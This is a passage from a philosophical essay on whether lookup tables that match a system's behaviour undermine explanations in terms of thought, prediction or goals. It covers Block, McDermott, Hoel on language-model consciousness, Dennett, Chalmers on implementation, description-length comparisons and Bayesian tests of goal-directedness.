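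Another rule is that no group of sentient beings may have created the table by acting out the conversations. McDermott supports this by starting with a plain case of cheating, in which an actor secretly types Aunt Bertha's replies. Now suppose that before each of the judge's remarks, 10³⁶⁷ actors each prepare a reply to a different possible remark, and the system plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. A crowd of 10⁷³⁴ could stay two remarks ahead, and an even larger crowd could record every conversation before the test began. McDermott sees no point at which the growing delay turns cheating into a fair entry. He quotes Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that prepared answers come from a human being just as much as the human contestant's answers do. The rule excludes the way Block, and everybody else, had imagined making the table.

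The remaining rule is that a computer model of a human mind must be left open as a possibility, at least if one sets aside phenomenal consciousness (what experiences feel like). McDermott thinks that much of cognitive science depends on this possibility, and that without it there would be no point in discussing a computer that passes the Turing test. The rule lets him start with a program that models Aunt Bertha and has beliefs and intentions if she does.

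McDermott first observes that a tree of conversations need not be a list on tape. One can treat each point in the tree as a state of a computer, and each remark as moving the computer to a new state. Even with his estimate of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points, a few kilobytes are enough to label the current one. Those kilobytes could contain structured information, such as the judge's name being Pradeep, and the computer could reason from it to reach its next state. The tree shows which state follows which but not how the computer gets from one to the next, so its existence doesn't show that the system is trivial. This argument doesn't cover a machine that really does just look up its replies, so McDermott needs another one for that case.

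That argument uses automatic program transformation. Compilers often rewrite programs to make them faster without changing their results. For example, a compiler may replace a loop that repeats an instruction with several copies of the instruction. McDermott claims that a series of such rewrites could turn the model of Aunt Bertha into a table.

The two-counter learner, for example, answers 1 after each bit if it has seen more 1s than 0s, and 0 otherwise. If it will receive at most two bits, the rewriting software makes one branch of the program for a first bit of 0 and another for a first bit of 1. In the branch for 1, the learner must have seen one 1 and no 0s, so the software does the comparison in advance and replaces it with the instruction "answer 1". It then splits that branch according to the second bit. If the second bit is 0, the counts are equal and the instruction is "answer 0";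 if it is 1, the instruction is "answer 1". Once the software has done the same for the other branch, there are six instructions, one for each history of one or two bits, and none of them involves counting or comparing.

Aunt Bertha's model repeatedly reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs and produces a reply. The software makes a branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible opening remarks, works out the new beliefs and the reply in each branch, and does the same for the next remark. It fixes any random numbers in advance and tracks how much of the hour is left, so the expansion eventually ends. McDermott sees no plausible point in this process at which the intelligent program stops being intelligent. On his view, if the original has mental states, so does the table, because it is only a strangely optimised version of the same program with a short life.

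McDermott applies this to randomly filled tables as well. Almost all of them produce gibberish, but he asks how one could rule out that a table good enough to pass the test is equivalent to an optimised model of a person. He also thinks that people misjudge the table by picturing someone who looks things up. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, compare it to a person who can find square roots only in a printed list and so doesn't fully understand them. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, because the lookup program is only one part of the system, and there is no reason to treat that part as the candidate for having a mind.

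### Where McDermott's argument could fail

One can hold that intelligence disappears without naming the point at which it does. Noon differs from midnight, though there is no exact minute at which day becomes night. In a further post, *RE: Implementation*, Hal (1999) raised the same problem about a computation that gradually replaces its calculations with local lookup tables. He noted that anyone who denies that the final table is conscious must say whether consciousness fades gradually or vanishes suddenly. Gradual loss is a coherent answer. In the learner's case, one can count what disappears, since each new branch moves one more comparison from the run to the preparation.

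McDermott's argument also requires the rewriting to preserve mental states, but the rewriting only guarantees that behaviour stays the same. Block argues that a system can have the behaviour without the mental states. McDermott's own example shows how much the rewriting changes internally. The original model might store the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb and use it whenever he comes up, so a programmer who changed that one fact would change every reply that depends on it. After the rewriting, "Herb" occurs in a huge number of separate rows, and changing one leaves the rest as they were. McDermott acknowledges that the store of beliefs has gone because it is no longer needed.

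He answers that one can still define what it is for the table to have a belief. Behaviourists failed to define beliefs in terms of behaviour because the list of relevant dispositions never seemed to end, and the items on it kept referring to other mental states. For a one-hour table the list is finite, although absurdly long. For example, the table could count as remembering the judge's name whenever the judge has given it and the table would supply it on request. Under such a definition, it is either true or false in each case that the table remembers the name. But the definition doesn't show that one state inside the table causes all the relevant replies, as the stored fact about Herb caused them in the original.

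In another footnote, Block gives a principle that would explain why this matters. He says that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, but denies intelligence to others because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. By that standard, he could grant that McDermott's original model thinks but deny that the table does. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly object that the table's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replies that the role differs only in detail. But if a belief depends partly on how one state helps to produce many others, the loss of a shared store seems to be more than a detail.

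McDermott's argument is also in tension with his own rule against acting out the conversations. He calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", yet in each branch the software has the judge's remark and all of the model's beliefs, and must work out how the model would react. With everything fixed, working out the reaction in advance amounts to running that part of the model. If running the model produces mental states, then preparing the table produces them too, in every conversation that anyone could have had with it, and the model has acted out the conversations, which the rule forbids the actors to do.

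McDermott could reply that the actors are cheating because they are not the machine under test, whereas the model is being tested and has only produced its answers in advance. That would remove the charge of cheating, but it would support Finney's picture of a channel into the past. The thinking would have happened while the software was preparing the table, and there would still be no reason to believe that any happens again when the table retrieves a row.

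McDermott shows that a table need not be written by human scriptwriters, and that picturing someone leafing through a list is not an argument. But his transformation does not establish that the table inherits the mental states of the program it came from. The learner example suggests that, for at least one kind of process, it does not, because the rewritten program gives the right answers without making the comparisons that originally produced them.

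### Replacing a language model with a table

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses a table to argue that today's large language models are not conscious. These models are trained on text to produce more text, and chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Hoel's conclusion is about experience, not about what causes a model to write one sentence instead of another.

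Hoel starts with how a scientist could test a theory of consciousness. The scientist uses the theory to predict what a system is experiencing from facts about its internal workings. Without relying on the theory, the scientist also infers the system's experience from its reports or other behaviour. In a laboratory, for instance, a volunteer might press a button to show which image they saw. The theory passes the test if the prediction and the inference agree. In Hoel's notation, O is the data from observing the system and E is the set of possible experiences, so prediction and inference are the functions pred: O → E and inf: O → E.

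Suppose someone replaces the system with another that has the same inputs and outputs but different workings. The inference stays the same because the behaviour has not changed. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the prediction can never change under such a replacement, he says it depends only on behaviour, as the inference does. The prediction and the inference could then never differ, so the theory would be untestable and trivial. An example would be the theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious.

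In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, Julian D'Costa (2026) illustrates the dilemma with two chips that multiply single digits. Given 7 × 8, one reads the stored answer, 56, from a 100-cell memory, while the other reaches it by adding and shifting in several steps. A theory that ties consciousness to the richness of internal computation would give the chips different scores although their outputs are identical, so it would fail Hoel's test. A theory based only on correct products would score them equally but only restate what the outputs already show.

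To cover theories about software as well as hardware, Hoel considers the shortest program that computes a given function. Such a program must exist for any computable function, even if nobody knows how to find it. If a theory treats a system's actual program differently from the shortest one, Hoel says that swapping them falsifies the theory. If the theory always treats them alike, the details of the actual program make no difference to it, since the shortest program depends only on the function. Hoel counts such a theory as trivial.

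He believes language models are especially vulnerable because they are close to systems that no testable, non-trivial theory could call conscious. A chain of known mathematical results connects a model to simpler kinds of network and finally to a lookup table. He thinks human brains may be an exception because people learn continually, whereas a deployed model's internal settings stay fixed. That exception holds only if something rules out replacing a brain with a table indexed by history, since such a table can match a learner over any bounded period without changing its entries.

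Hoel's test also depends on trusting the inference from behaviour to consciousness after the replacement. Suppose a theory implies that a language model is conscious and an equivalent table isn't. The table talks exactly as the model does, so the inference gives the same result for both and conflicts with the theory's prediction about the table. But Hoel doesn't think the table is conscious either, so a defender of the theory could say that the prediction was right and the inference was wrong. Block's chess player supports this reply, since learning how a performance came about can properly change what one infers from it. Hoel could answer that a theory becomes untestable if its supporters may throw out the evidence whenever it conflicts with the theory. That worry is fair, but the remedy is to set rules for when behaviour is good evidence, rather than to treat it as equally good evidence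 in every system.

The other half of the dilemma also has a gap, because the prediction and the inference can disagree even if they depend on the same source. A theory could use only a system's behaviour and still contradict what the system says about itself, for example by counting it as conscious only if it remembers earlier conversations.

D'Costa instead objects that nobody could ever observe the table. His example is Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, each from a vocabulary of 50,688. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes. A table with a row for every possible input would take up about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, and data centres covering every planet in the galaxy could store only a negligible fraction of it. Since an inference must come from observing something that actually behaves, D'Costa argues that there is no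 inference about the table for the theory's prediction to contradict.

A commenter on D'Costa's essay, apparently Hoel, replies that the replacement never had to be buildable. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, they would not be reassured to learn that it was too large to construct. The commenter adds that the table is only the simplest link in the chain, and that other networks or the shortest program could take its place.

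The reply about general relativity is only partly convincing. Just as physicists can work out what an unbuildable machine would do, anyone can work out what the table would print, because its entries are copies of the model's outputs. D'Costa is therefore wrong to treat its behaviour as undefined. But nobody can work out from the entries whether the table would have experiences, which is the point on which the theories disagree. D'Costa's complaint about storage doesn't apply to the shortest program, which can be no longer than the 40-gigabyte original. But that program isn't obviously simple in the way the table is. It may do much of the same processing as the model, so the intuition that a mere list cannot be conscious doesn't carry over to it.

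D'Costa's title also claims more than his calculation supports. The size of the table shows that any real system that talks like a language model must have some internal structure beyond a list of every input. It doesn't show that this structure is conscious, just as the impossibility of storing every product of two long numbers doesn't show that a calculator is conscious.

Hoel's dilemma also doesn't apply in the same way to claims about how a system produces its behaviour. Scientists have to rely on reports and behaviour to check a theory's claims about conscious experience. But an engineer can open D'Costa's two chips and find a memory cell containing 56 in one and a circuit that adds and shifts in the other. Inspection could therefore show that the claim that one chip retrieves its answer and the other calculates it is false, even though their answers never differ.

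## Whether the claim that a table could do it explains anything

Even if inspection shows that the heating controller really does predict and compare, someone who uses the deflationary argument can still hold that this explains nothing, because a table would have produced the same actions. The vacuity objection attacks that last step:

1. If a system has finitely many possible inputs at each step and runs for a limited time, some history-indexed table gives the same responses.
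2. So "some table would do the same" is true of the thermostat, the predictive controller and the box that emits random noises, and it would have been true of them whatever they had done.
3. A statement that would be true whatever a system did cannot explain why it did one thing and not another. Nor is it evidence against any other explanation.
4. So the existence of a table gives no reason to doubt that the controller switched the heating on because of its predictions.

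To illustrate the third step, suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that a controller predicts temperatures. A matching table is certain to exist whether or not the controller does, so hearing about the table should leave that person's confidence at 70 per cent.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't weaken Block's argument. He needs only one possible counterexample, and it doesn't matter that similar ones exist for every other behaviour. The mere existence of a table can show that a behaviour doesn't logically require thought or prediction, but not how a particular system produces it.

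### From some table to a particular table

An engineer who presents a completed table for the controller makes a much riskier claim. The table is wrong if the controller leaves the heating off after a history whose row contains "on".

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a similar difference between a method of sending pictures and a particular message. His pictures consist of 900 dots, each black or white. A "bit map" gives the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. The method works for any picture, including random speckle, so we learn nothing about a picture from the fact that it has a bit map. But a particular bit map specifies one of 2⁹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10²⁷⁰) possible pictures.

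Even a correct table doesn't explain why it has the rows it has. If the engineer copied the rows from the controller, they only record the behaviour that needs explaining.

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, makes a related complaint about scientific laws. In the McGurk effect, people tend to hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Citing the effect to explain why someone misheard a consonant only repeats the finding in general terms. Cummins compares this to the doctors in Molière who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Even an elegant formula can have this fault. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, but nobody thinks it explains why hydrogen emits them.

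Cummins goes further and suggests that no law explains in the way required by an older theory, which held that explaining an event means deducing it from laws and starting conditions. His main evidence is that philosophers have failed to find a test that separates explanatory laws from formulas like Balmer's, but this doesn't prove that no such test exists. The case against the table doesn't depend on his broader claim, because a table only lists what happens after each history and doesn't state a general law.

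### When a table is explanation enough

Sometimes people only want a forecast. Cummins points out that sailors predicted the tides from printed tables for centuries, and he says that Newton's explanation of the tides did not improve the predictions. His claim about Newton is too strong for modern tide tables, which use the known periods of the moon's and sun's motions, but people could predict tides before they understood them. People can also understand something without being able to predict it. Physicists understand why a falling leaf swirls but cannot predict its path, and someone who has the full rules of a computing machine may be unable to predict its next step if they don't know its starting state.

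The philosopher Jerry Fodor says in *Explanations in Psychology* that whether an explanation is appropriate depends on the question. An insurance agent who asks for an explanation of a fire doesn't want the one a physicist could give. Similarly, a householder who wants to know whether the heating will be on at six o'clock needs only the right row of the table. An account of how the controller predicts temperatures would be slower to use and no more accurate.

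In other cases the table is the mechanism, as in the thermostat and the multiplying chip that reads its answers from memory. If a technician changed the chip's stored answer for 7 × 8 from 56 to 57, the chip would display 57. The vacuity objection does not apply here, because inspecting the chip could refute the claim that it consults this table.

### What would have happened otherwise

The technician's change to the memory cell is the kind of test that the philosopher James Woodward treats as central to explanation. On his account, an explanation identifies what an outcome depends on, so that people can work out how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on one of those factors. Intervening on a factor roughly means changing it without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome.

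In the earlier example, the heating controller predicted the temperature of a 19 °C room by adding two degrees for an hour of heating and subtracting three for an hour without it. Suppose a technician changes the two degrees to six. The controller now predicts 25 °C with the heating on, five degrees from the 20 °C target, and 16 °C with it off, four degrees from the target, so it leaves the heating off. Someone who knows that the controller predicts and compares could have foreseen this, but someone with only a table copied from the original controller could not, because the relevant row still contains "on" and the table has no entry for the rule.

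So the controller and its table can give the same output for every sequence of temperatures and still respond differently when someone alters their parts, just as McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha and its table do when someone changes the name "Herb".

A defender of the table could add rows for the technician's changes. The new table would list what the controller does after every history with every possible setting of its rule, and someone could use it to answer Woodward's questions correctly. But to write it, someone would have to know that the controller contains a rule about heat and that changing the rule affects what the controller does. The table's labels would then include the predictive account, so the defender could no longer use the table to show that this account is unnecessary for explaining what the controller does.

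Dennett applies the same test to beliefs. He imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would understand it. Changing the colour or the lettering would have less effect than changing what passers-by take it to mean. He concludes that an explanation of the crowd should cite beliefs about the sign, and he rejects the suggestion that his view leaves beliefs without causal power.

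### Patterns that a complete prediction leaves out

McCarthy's observer, who has the complete listing of a program and unlimited time, could predict everything the program does without mentioning beliefs. Dennett answers that this observer could still miss something real. By his definition, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found it. For example, one of his pictures shows five black bars with a few stray dots. The description "Ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer bits than the 900 in the bit map. Bits can also be used to compare tables with programs, but Dennett is mainly concerned with which descriptions of behaviour pick out something real.

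He illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. These rules are enough to predict the whole future of any starting arrangement. They also allow someone to build a working computer out of cells. One design for a self-copying machine that contains such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, and a screen showing them at a millimetre each would be about three kilometres wide.

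Suppose a computer of this kind is playing chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells formed a chess computer could instead look for White's best move. This second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

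Dennett argues that descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires matter even to observers who have no need to save work. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone, without treating anyone as having beliefs. He says they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only such descriptions bring out.

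Talk of goals can be useful because it describes tendencies that single rows of a lookup table don't show. A complete table for the chess player contains every case in which it protects its queen, but someone who read only single rows would not learn that it tends to do so. That tendency is a fact about the player, and knowing it helps people predict moves in positions they have never seen.

But a lookup table that plays chess would also show the tendency in its moves. If patterns in behaviour are enough for goals and beliefs, then Block's machine has them too, at least for an hour. Dennett's argument therefore supports the usefulness of describing a system in terms of goals, but it doesn't show that the system predicts and compares.

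Dennett accepts that different processes can produce the same pattern. He made some of his pictures by printing sharp black bars and adding random dots. He made others by scattering dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly choosing three dots in a column and giving all three the majority colour, until edges began to appear. Both kinds look like noisy bars, and he thinks it can be reasonable to ignore how they were made and use the simplest description. According to Dennett, Fodor is stricter and requires the pattern of beliefs to match a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that evolution can produce behaviour that follows a sensible rule without the animal representing the rule, just as birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

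### Programs as explanations

To understand how a system works, a person has to distinguish between different causes of the same pattern. Fodor notes that identical-looking movements can come from different mechanisms, and so from different psychological processes. Different movements can also amount to the same behaviour. A rat that has learned to swim to the right in a maze may run to the right when the water is gone, without further training. A table of the rat's movements lists the swimming and the running as unrelated outputs. To explain why a rat that learns one can also do the other, a psychologist has to describe the rat in terms that group the two together.

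Cummins describes in more detail how a program can explain a capacity, such as the capacity to multiply. He breaks the capacity down into simpler ones that produce it when exercised in the right order. He compares this to an assembly line, where each worker does a simple task and the order of the tasks accounts for the finished product. The controller's capacity to keep a room near 20 °C breaks down in this way into reading a thermometer, adding and subtracting degrees, measuring distances from the target and picking the smaller distance.

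One can also break down a table's capacity into matching an input and reading out an entry. This explains how a table-driven device gives its answers but not why they are right, because all the difficult work was done in preparing the entries.

Two programs for the same capacity can differ in incidental ways, such as how long they take. In Cummins's example, two machines both multiply correctly, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. The second takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The first takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 have the same number of digits. Cummins calls the delay an incidental effect. Explaining it isn't the main purpose of a theory of multiplication, but it helps to show which theory is true.

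A third machine could fake the delay by calculating how long repeated addition would take and then waiting that long. McDermott's table, which stores the timing of Aunt Bertha's replies, does something similar. Cummins suggests that an investigator might expose the fake by disabling the timing without affecting the multiplication, or by giving the machine numbers so large that calculating the delay takes longer than the delay itself.

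Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, describes the task in terms of functions instead of programs. On this view, if cognition is the computation of functions, the task is to find out which functions explain which cognitive phenomena. The controller and its table compute the same function over the period the table covers. Naming that function explains something about both, since it identifies what they have to get right, but it cannot explain why one of them goes wrong after a change to its heating rule and the other doesn't.

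### Whether goals can be fitted to anything

Defenders of the table reply that one can also find a goal for any behaviour. If a scoring rule gives one point for whatever response a system makes to each history and no points for any other response, the system gets the highest possible score. By this method, the box that emits random noises is pursuing the goal of emitting exactly those noises.

The counter-charge is correct about this kind of goal, which is only the table with points added. Saying that some goal fits the system is as empty as saying that some table does. But a goal that someone names in advance can be shown to be wrong. For example, if we say that the controller's goal is to keep the room as close as possible to 20 °C, and that it can predict correctly, then our description is wrong if it heats a room that is already at 30 °C.

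In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that even careful measures of goals are not objective. One of their targets is a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this measure, a system scores highly for a goal if we can predict its choices well by assuming it is pursuing that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze therefore scores higher for wanting cheese than one that wanders at random.

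Rajcic and Søgaard test the idea on odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone does as well as a stone could. MacDermott and colleagues may be able to exclude the stone, since they proved that no system counts as pursuing a goal it cannot affect. But if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, whether the mouse can affect its goal depends on how the researcher models the situation.

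A more serious problem is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or something yellow. These goals predict the same movements in a maze with one piece of yellow cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

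That conclusion supports only part of the counter-charge. Once a researcher has fixed the goal, the maze and the method of scoring, the two mice get different scores no matter who is watching. The score depends on the researcher's choices, but those choices don't determine how the mice move. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that success in one setting leaves many goals possible. Some of their own questions suggest how to narrow down those goals, such as whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one.

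Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals have no unique internal signature, though they allow that the result might be due to the programs they used. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in any case, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't choose actions. Failing to read the task from the raw numbers also doesn't show that they contain no trace of it.

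Dennett accepts a related form of indeterminacy. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over many years, but they disagree about a few crucial cases, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. But he doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable, since someone who has to invent ever stranger beliefs to save an interpretation has good reason to give it up.

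Another difficulty is that a description in terms of goals can predict everything a system has done so far and still fail in circumstances unlike any the system has met. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things behave alike until someone puts a yellow sponge in the maze. Confidence that the description will work in new circumstances has to rest on something besides past success, such as how the system works, how it learned, or how similar systems have behaved.

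A table made from observations has no rows for the new circumstances, so it predicts nothing about them, whereas the goal yields a prediction that could turn out false. But knowing the mechanism gives a better reason for confidence than either. An engineer who knows that the controller calculates two temperatures and picks the one nearer the target has a reason to expect it to do the same at readings nobody has tried.

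### Whether a rock runs every program

This appeal to mechanism assumes that claims about inner workings are not also empty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that many of them are. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them, and Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every such automaton that takes no input. If he was right, saying that a system runs a particular program explains as little as saying that some table would do the same.

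Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so he can treat each of the seven minutes as a different physical state. He labels the first, third, fifth and seventh of these "A" and the others "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

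Chalmers replies that the labels match only one run. A system runs an automaton only if it would move to state B if it were in state A, however it got there. Putnam's labels don't guarantee this, since a slight change in the rock's surroundings at 12:03 might have put it into a condition with no label. The system must also have the right transitions for states it never enters during the run.

Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough for automata without inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through a series of states regardless of what happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's ticks can stand for the automaton's run from its usual starting state. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a state missing from the first run, and so on. The object then satisfies every transition the automaton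 requires. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow fixed sequences.

If an object also keeps a record of every input it has received, each history of inputs puts it into a different state. We can then label that state with whatever state an automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever it receives, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime but always prints 0. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's program. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, and notes that a giant lookup table might likewise count as running every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. On that definition, the controller's table would predict and compare.

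Chalmers solves this by describing a system's state as a list of components, each in its own region of the system, and requiring the transitions to hold for every combination of components. After the earlier learner receives 1, 0, 1, its counters stand at one 0 and two 1s. If a technician sets the 0 counter to three and another 1 arrives, the counts are equal and the learner answers 0 instead of 1. The technician cannot make the same change to the table, because it has no separate part that holds the number of 0s. Chalmers's requirement therefore distinguishes the learner from its table for the same reason that Woodward's interventions do.

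The requirement does not exclude every false copy. Chalmers describes one that meets it, a copy of a three-part system in which each part records the previous contents of all three parts. This copy triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger than at the start. No such system could run for long in our universe, but Chalmers still wants to exclude it in principle. He suggests that the same kind of mechanism should underlie every use of a given transition, but leaves the details open. The original requirement may also be too strict, since ordinary computers don't always keep each component in a fixed place.

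*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which, over a limited time, every open physical system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through on a particular run. Chalmers had already granted that Putnam's labels capture such a sequence. Unused possibilities clearly matter to explanation, because an explanation has to support conclusions about what would have happened if something had been different. Whether they could also affect what a system experiences is a further dispute about consciousness.

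Shagrir argues that existing theories of what it takes to run an automaton, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to run several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that most systems run more than one, as a computer does when it has two programs open. So several descriptions of a system's workings can be true together, while others are still false. The description "it predicts two temperatures and compares them" can be true of the controller and false of both the rock and the table.

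## Comparing tables and programs by length of description

Every bounded behaviour has a lookup table, but only some behaviours also have a program much shorter than the table. One can compare the two by description length, the number of bits needed to write each one down in a fixed language. At one bit per answer, the two-counter learner's table for runs of up to thirty bits takes about 268 megabytes, while the learner's program might need a few hundred bits. The box that emits random noises probably has no program much shorter than a recording of the noises.

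A table could reproduce the behaviour of both systems, but only the learner's behaviour could also be reproduced by a program millions of times shorter. No such program would exist if the learner had tossed a coin for each answer. We therefore learn something about the learner's behaviour from the fact that a short program can reproduce it, but not from the fact that a table can.

### How short a table can be

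A defender of the table might say that nobody has to write it out so wastefully, since a good code gives frequent entries short strings of bits and rare entries longer ones. Suppose a table has m entries, counting inputs as well as responses, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times and has a code of lᵢ bits. The codes sit end to end, so a reader must be able to tell where each one stops. According to the Kraft–McMillan inequality, that is possible only if

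2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

The inequality works like a budget, and shorter codes use up more of it. The table's total length is n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + …, and it is smallest when moving a little of the budget from one entry to another gains nothing. This happens when 2^(−lᵢ) is proportional to nᵢ. The budget adds up to 1 and the counts add up to m, so 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/m and lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ). The shortest possible total is therefore

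L = n₁ log₂(m/n₁) + n₂ log₂(m/n₂) + …

For example, suppose a table has eight entries, in which one value occurs four times, another twice and two others once each. The best codes for these values have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entries take 14 bits in total, compared with 16 if every value had a two-bit code. But the table still grows as it covers more inputs. If all m entries are different, their total length L is m log₂ m bits. A program that calculates the responses stays the same length however many inputs it receives, so a large enough table will always be longer.

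Addition modulo 113, which researchers have trained small neural networks to do, is a convenient example. It works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. If the rows are in a fixed order, the table needs to store only the answers. Each of the 113 answers occurs equally often, so shortening the code for one would lengthen the codes for others, and each takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. The whole table takes roughly 87,000 bits.

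Suppose a program for the same task takes 500 bits. A table is then shorter only if it has at most 73 rows. If the rows are in no particular order, the table must also store the two numbers in each question, which triples the bits per row and lowers the limit to 24 rows.

The figure of 73 is also about how many correct sums it takes for an observer who sees only the answers to favor the program over the tables. Suppose the observer gives the 500-bit program a starting probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and divides the rest equally among all possible tables of answers. Each correct sum rules out 112 of every 113 remaining tables. After 73 correct sums, the surviving tables together are still more probable than the program, but after 74 the program is more probable. The program also predicts the next answer, whereas the surviving tables are split evenly among the 113 possible answers.

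A limit on size can rule out a table directly. If a device is known to store at most one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, an ordered table inside it could hold about 1,200 answers. If the device gets 1,300 different sums right, it can't be relying on a separate stored answer for each. Shieber's calculation about conversation has the same form, but uses the storage capacity of the universe as the limit.

This test doesn't show that the device adds correctly in general, because it might contain a program for some other function that agrees with addition on those 1,300 sums. The device may also use a smaller table as one step in a calculation. For example, a device could square the last digit of any whole number by calculating that digit and then looking up its square in a table of ten rows. The calculation lets ten rows cover an unlimited number of inputs.

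### Whether computing a function is only compressing its table

A sceptic may say that a program for a function is just a very good compression of the function's table, so calculating differs from looking up only in how compactly the same information is stored. If responses are all that matters, this is true by definition, since any two programs that give the same responses to every input encode the same table.

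One answer is that differences in structure lead to differences in behaviour once the range of inputs is wide enough. A program that adds whole numbers can add two numbers that nobody has listed, but a finite table has no entry for them. Knowing which one a device uses therefore helps predict how it will respond to untested inputs. This answer fails if a table covers every input that could ever arrive, though for people and language models the possible inputs far outnumber anything they could store. The sceptic can also fairly say that "is it a table?" is a crude question, because most real programs mix calculation with stored values, and predicting one usually requires knowing which calculation it performs.

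A harder problem with treating length as a test for calculation is that a long table can have a short description. The derivation above makes the table long by requiring a separate entry for each row. But the heating controller's table for one day, with its 5 × 10³⁸ rows, can also be described as "run the controller on every possible history and write down its answers". Similarly, the table that McDermott derives from his model of Aunt Bertha can be described by giving the model and the instructions for rewriting it. A program slightly longer than 500 bits could also fill its memory with all 12,769 sums at startup and then only retrieve them.

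That program has a short description but answers by lookup. Description length therefore measures how much information someone had to supply at the start. A short description is good evidence that nobody supplied the answers one by one, but it doesn't show what happens inside the device when a question arrives.

### Weighing goals against reactions

A description in terms of goals can be shorter than a list of responses. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this to compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as a lookup table. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it.

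They give each kind a starting probability of one half. Many particular devices and goals are possible, so they take a weighted average over each kind to get M_d and M_g, the probabilities that the device and agent descriptions assign to the observed actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

M_g / (M_d + M_g).

In the idealised version of the method, a device description ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This weighting also helps answer the objection that goals can be fitted to anything, because a goal that awards points for exactly the noises a random box made takes about as many bits to state as the noises themselves.

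The experiments use a simpler version in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table with 24 rows, one for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. The table may give probabilities instead of a definite move, and the calculation initially gives no move more weight than another in any row. There are four agent descriptions, one for each balloon. For each, a planning algorithm works out the best moves from every square, and the calculation allows for various rates of mistakes.

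In one test the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The device descriptions together gave its path a probability of about 1 in 77 million, while the agent descriptions gave it about 1 in 82,000. The evidence favoured an agent by a factor of about 940, which makes the probability of an agent more than 99.8 per cent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by a factor of more than 200 million.

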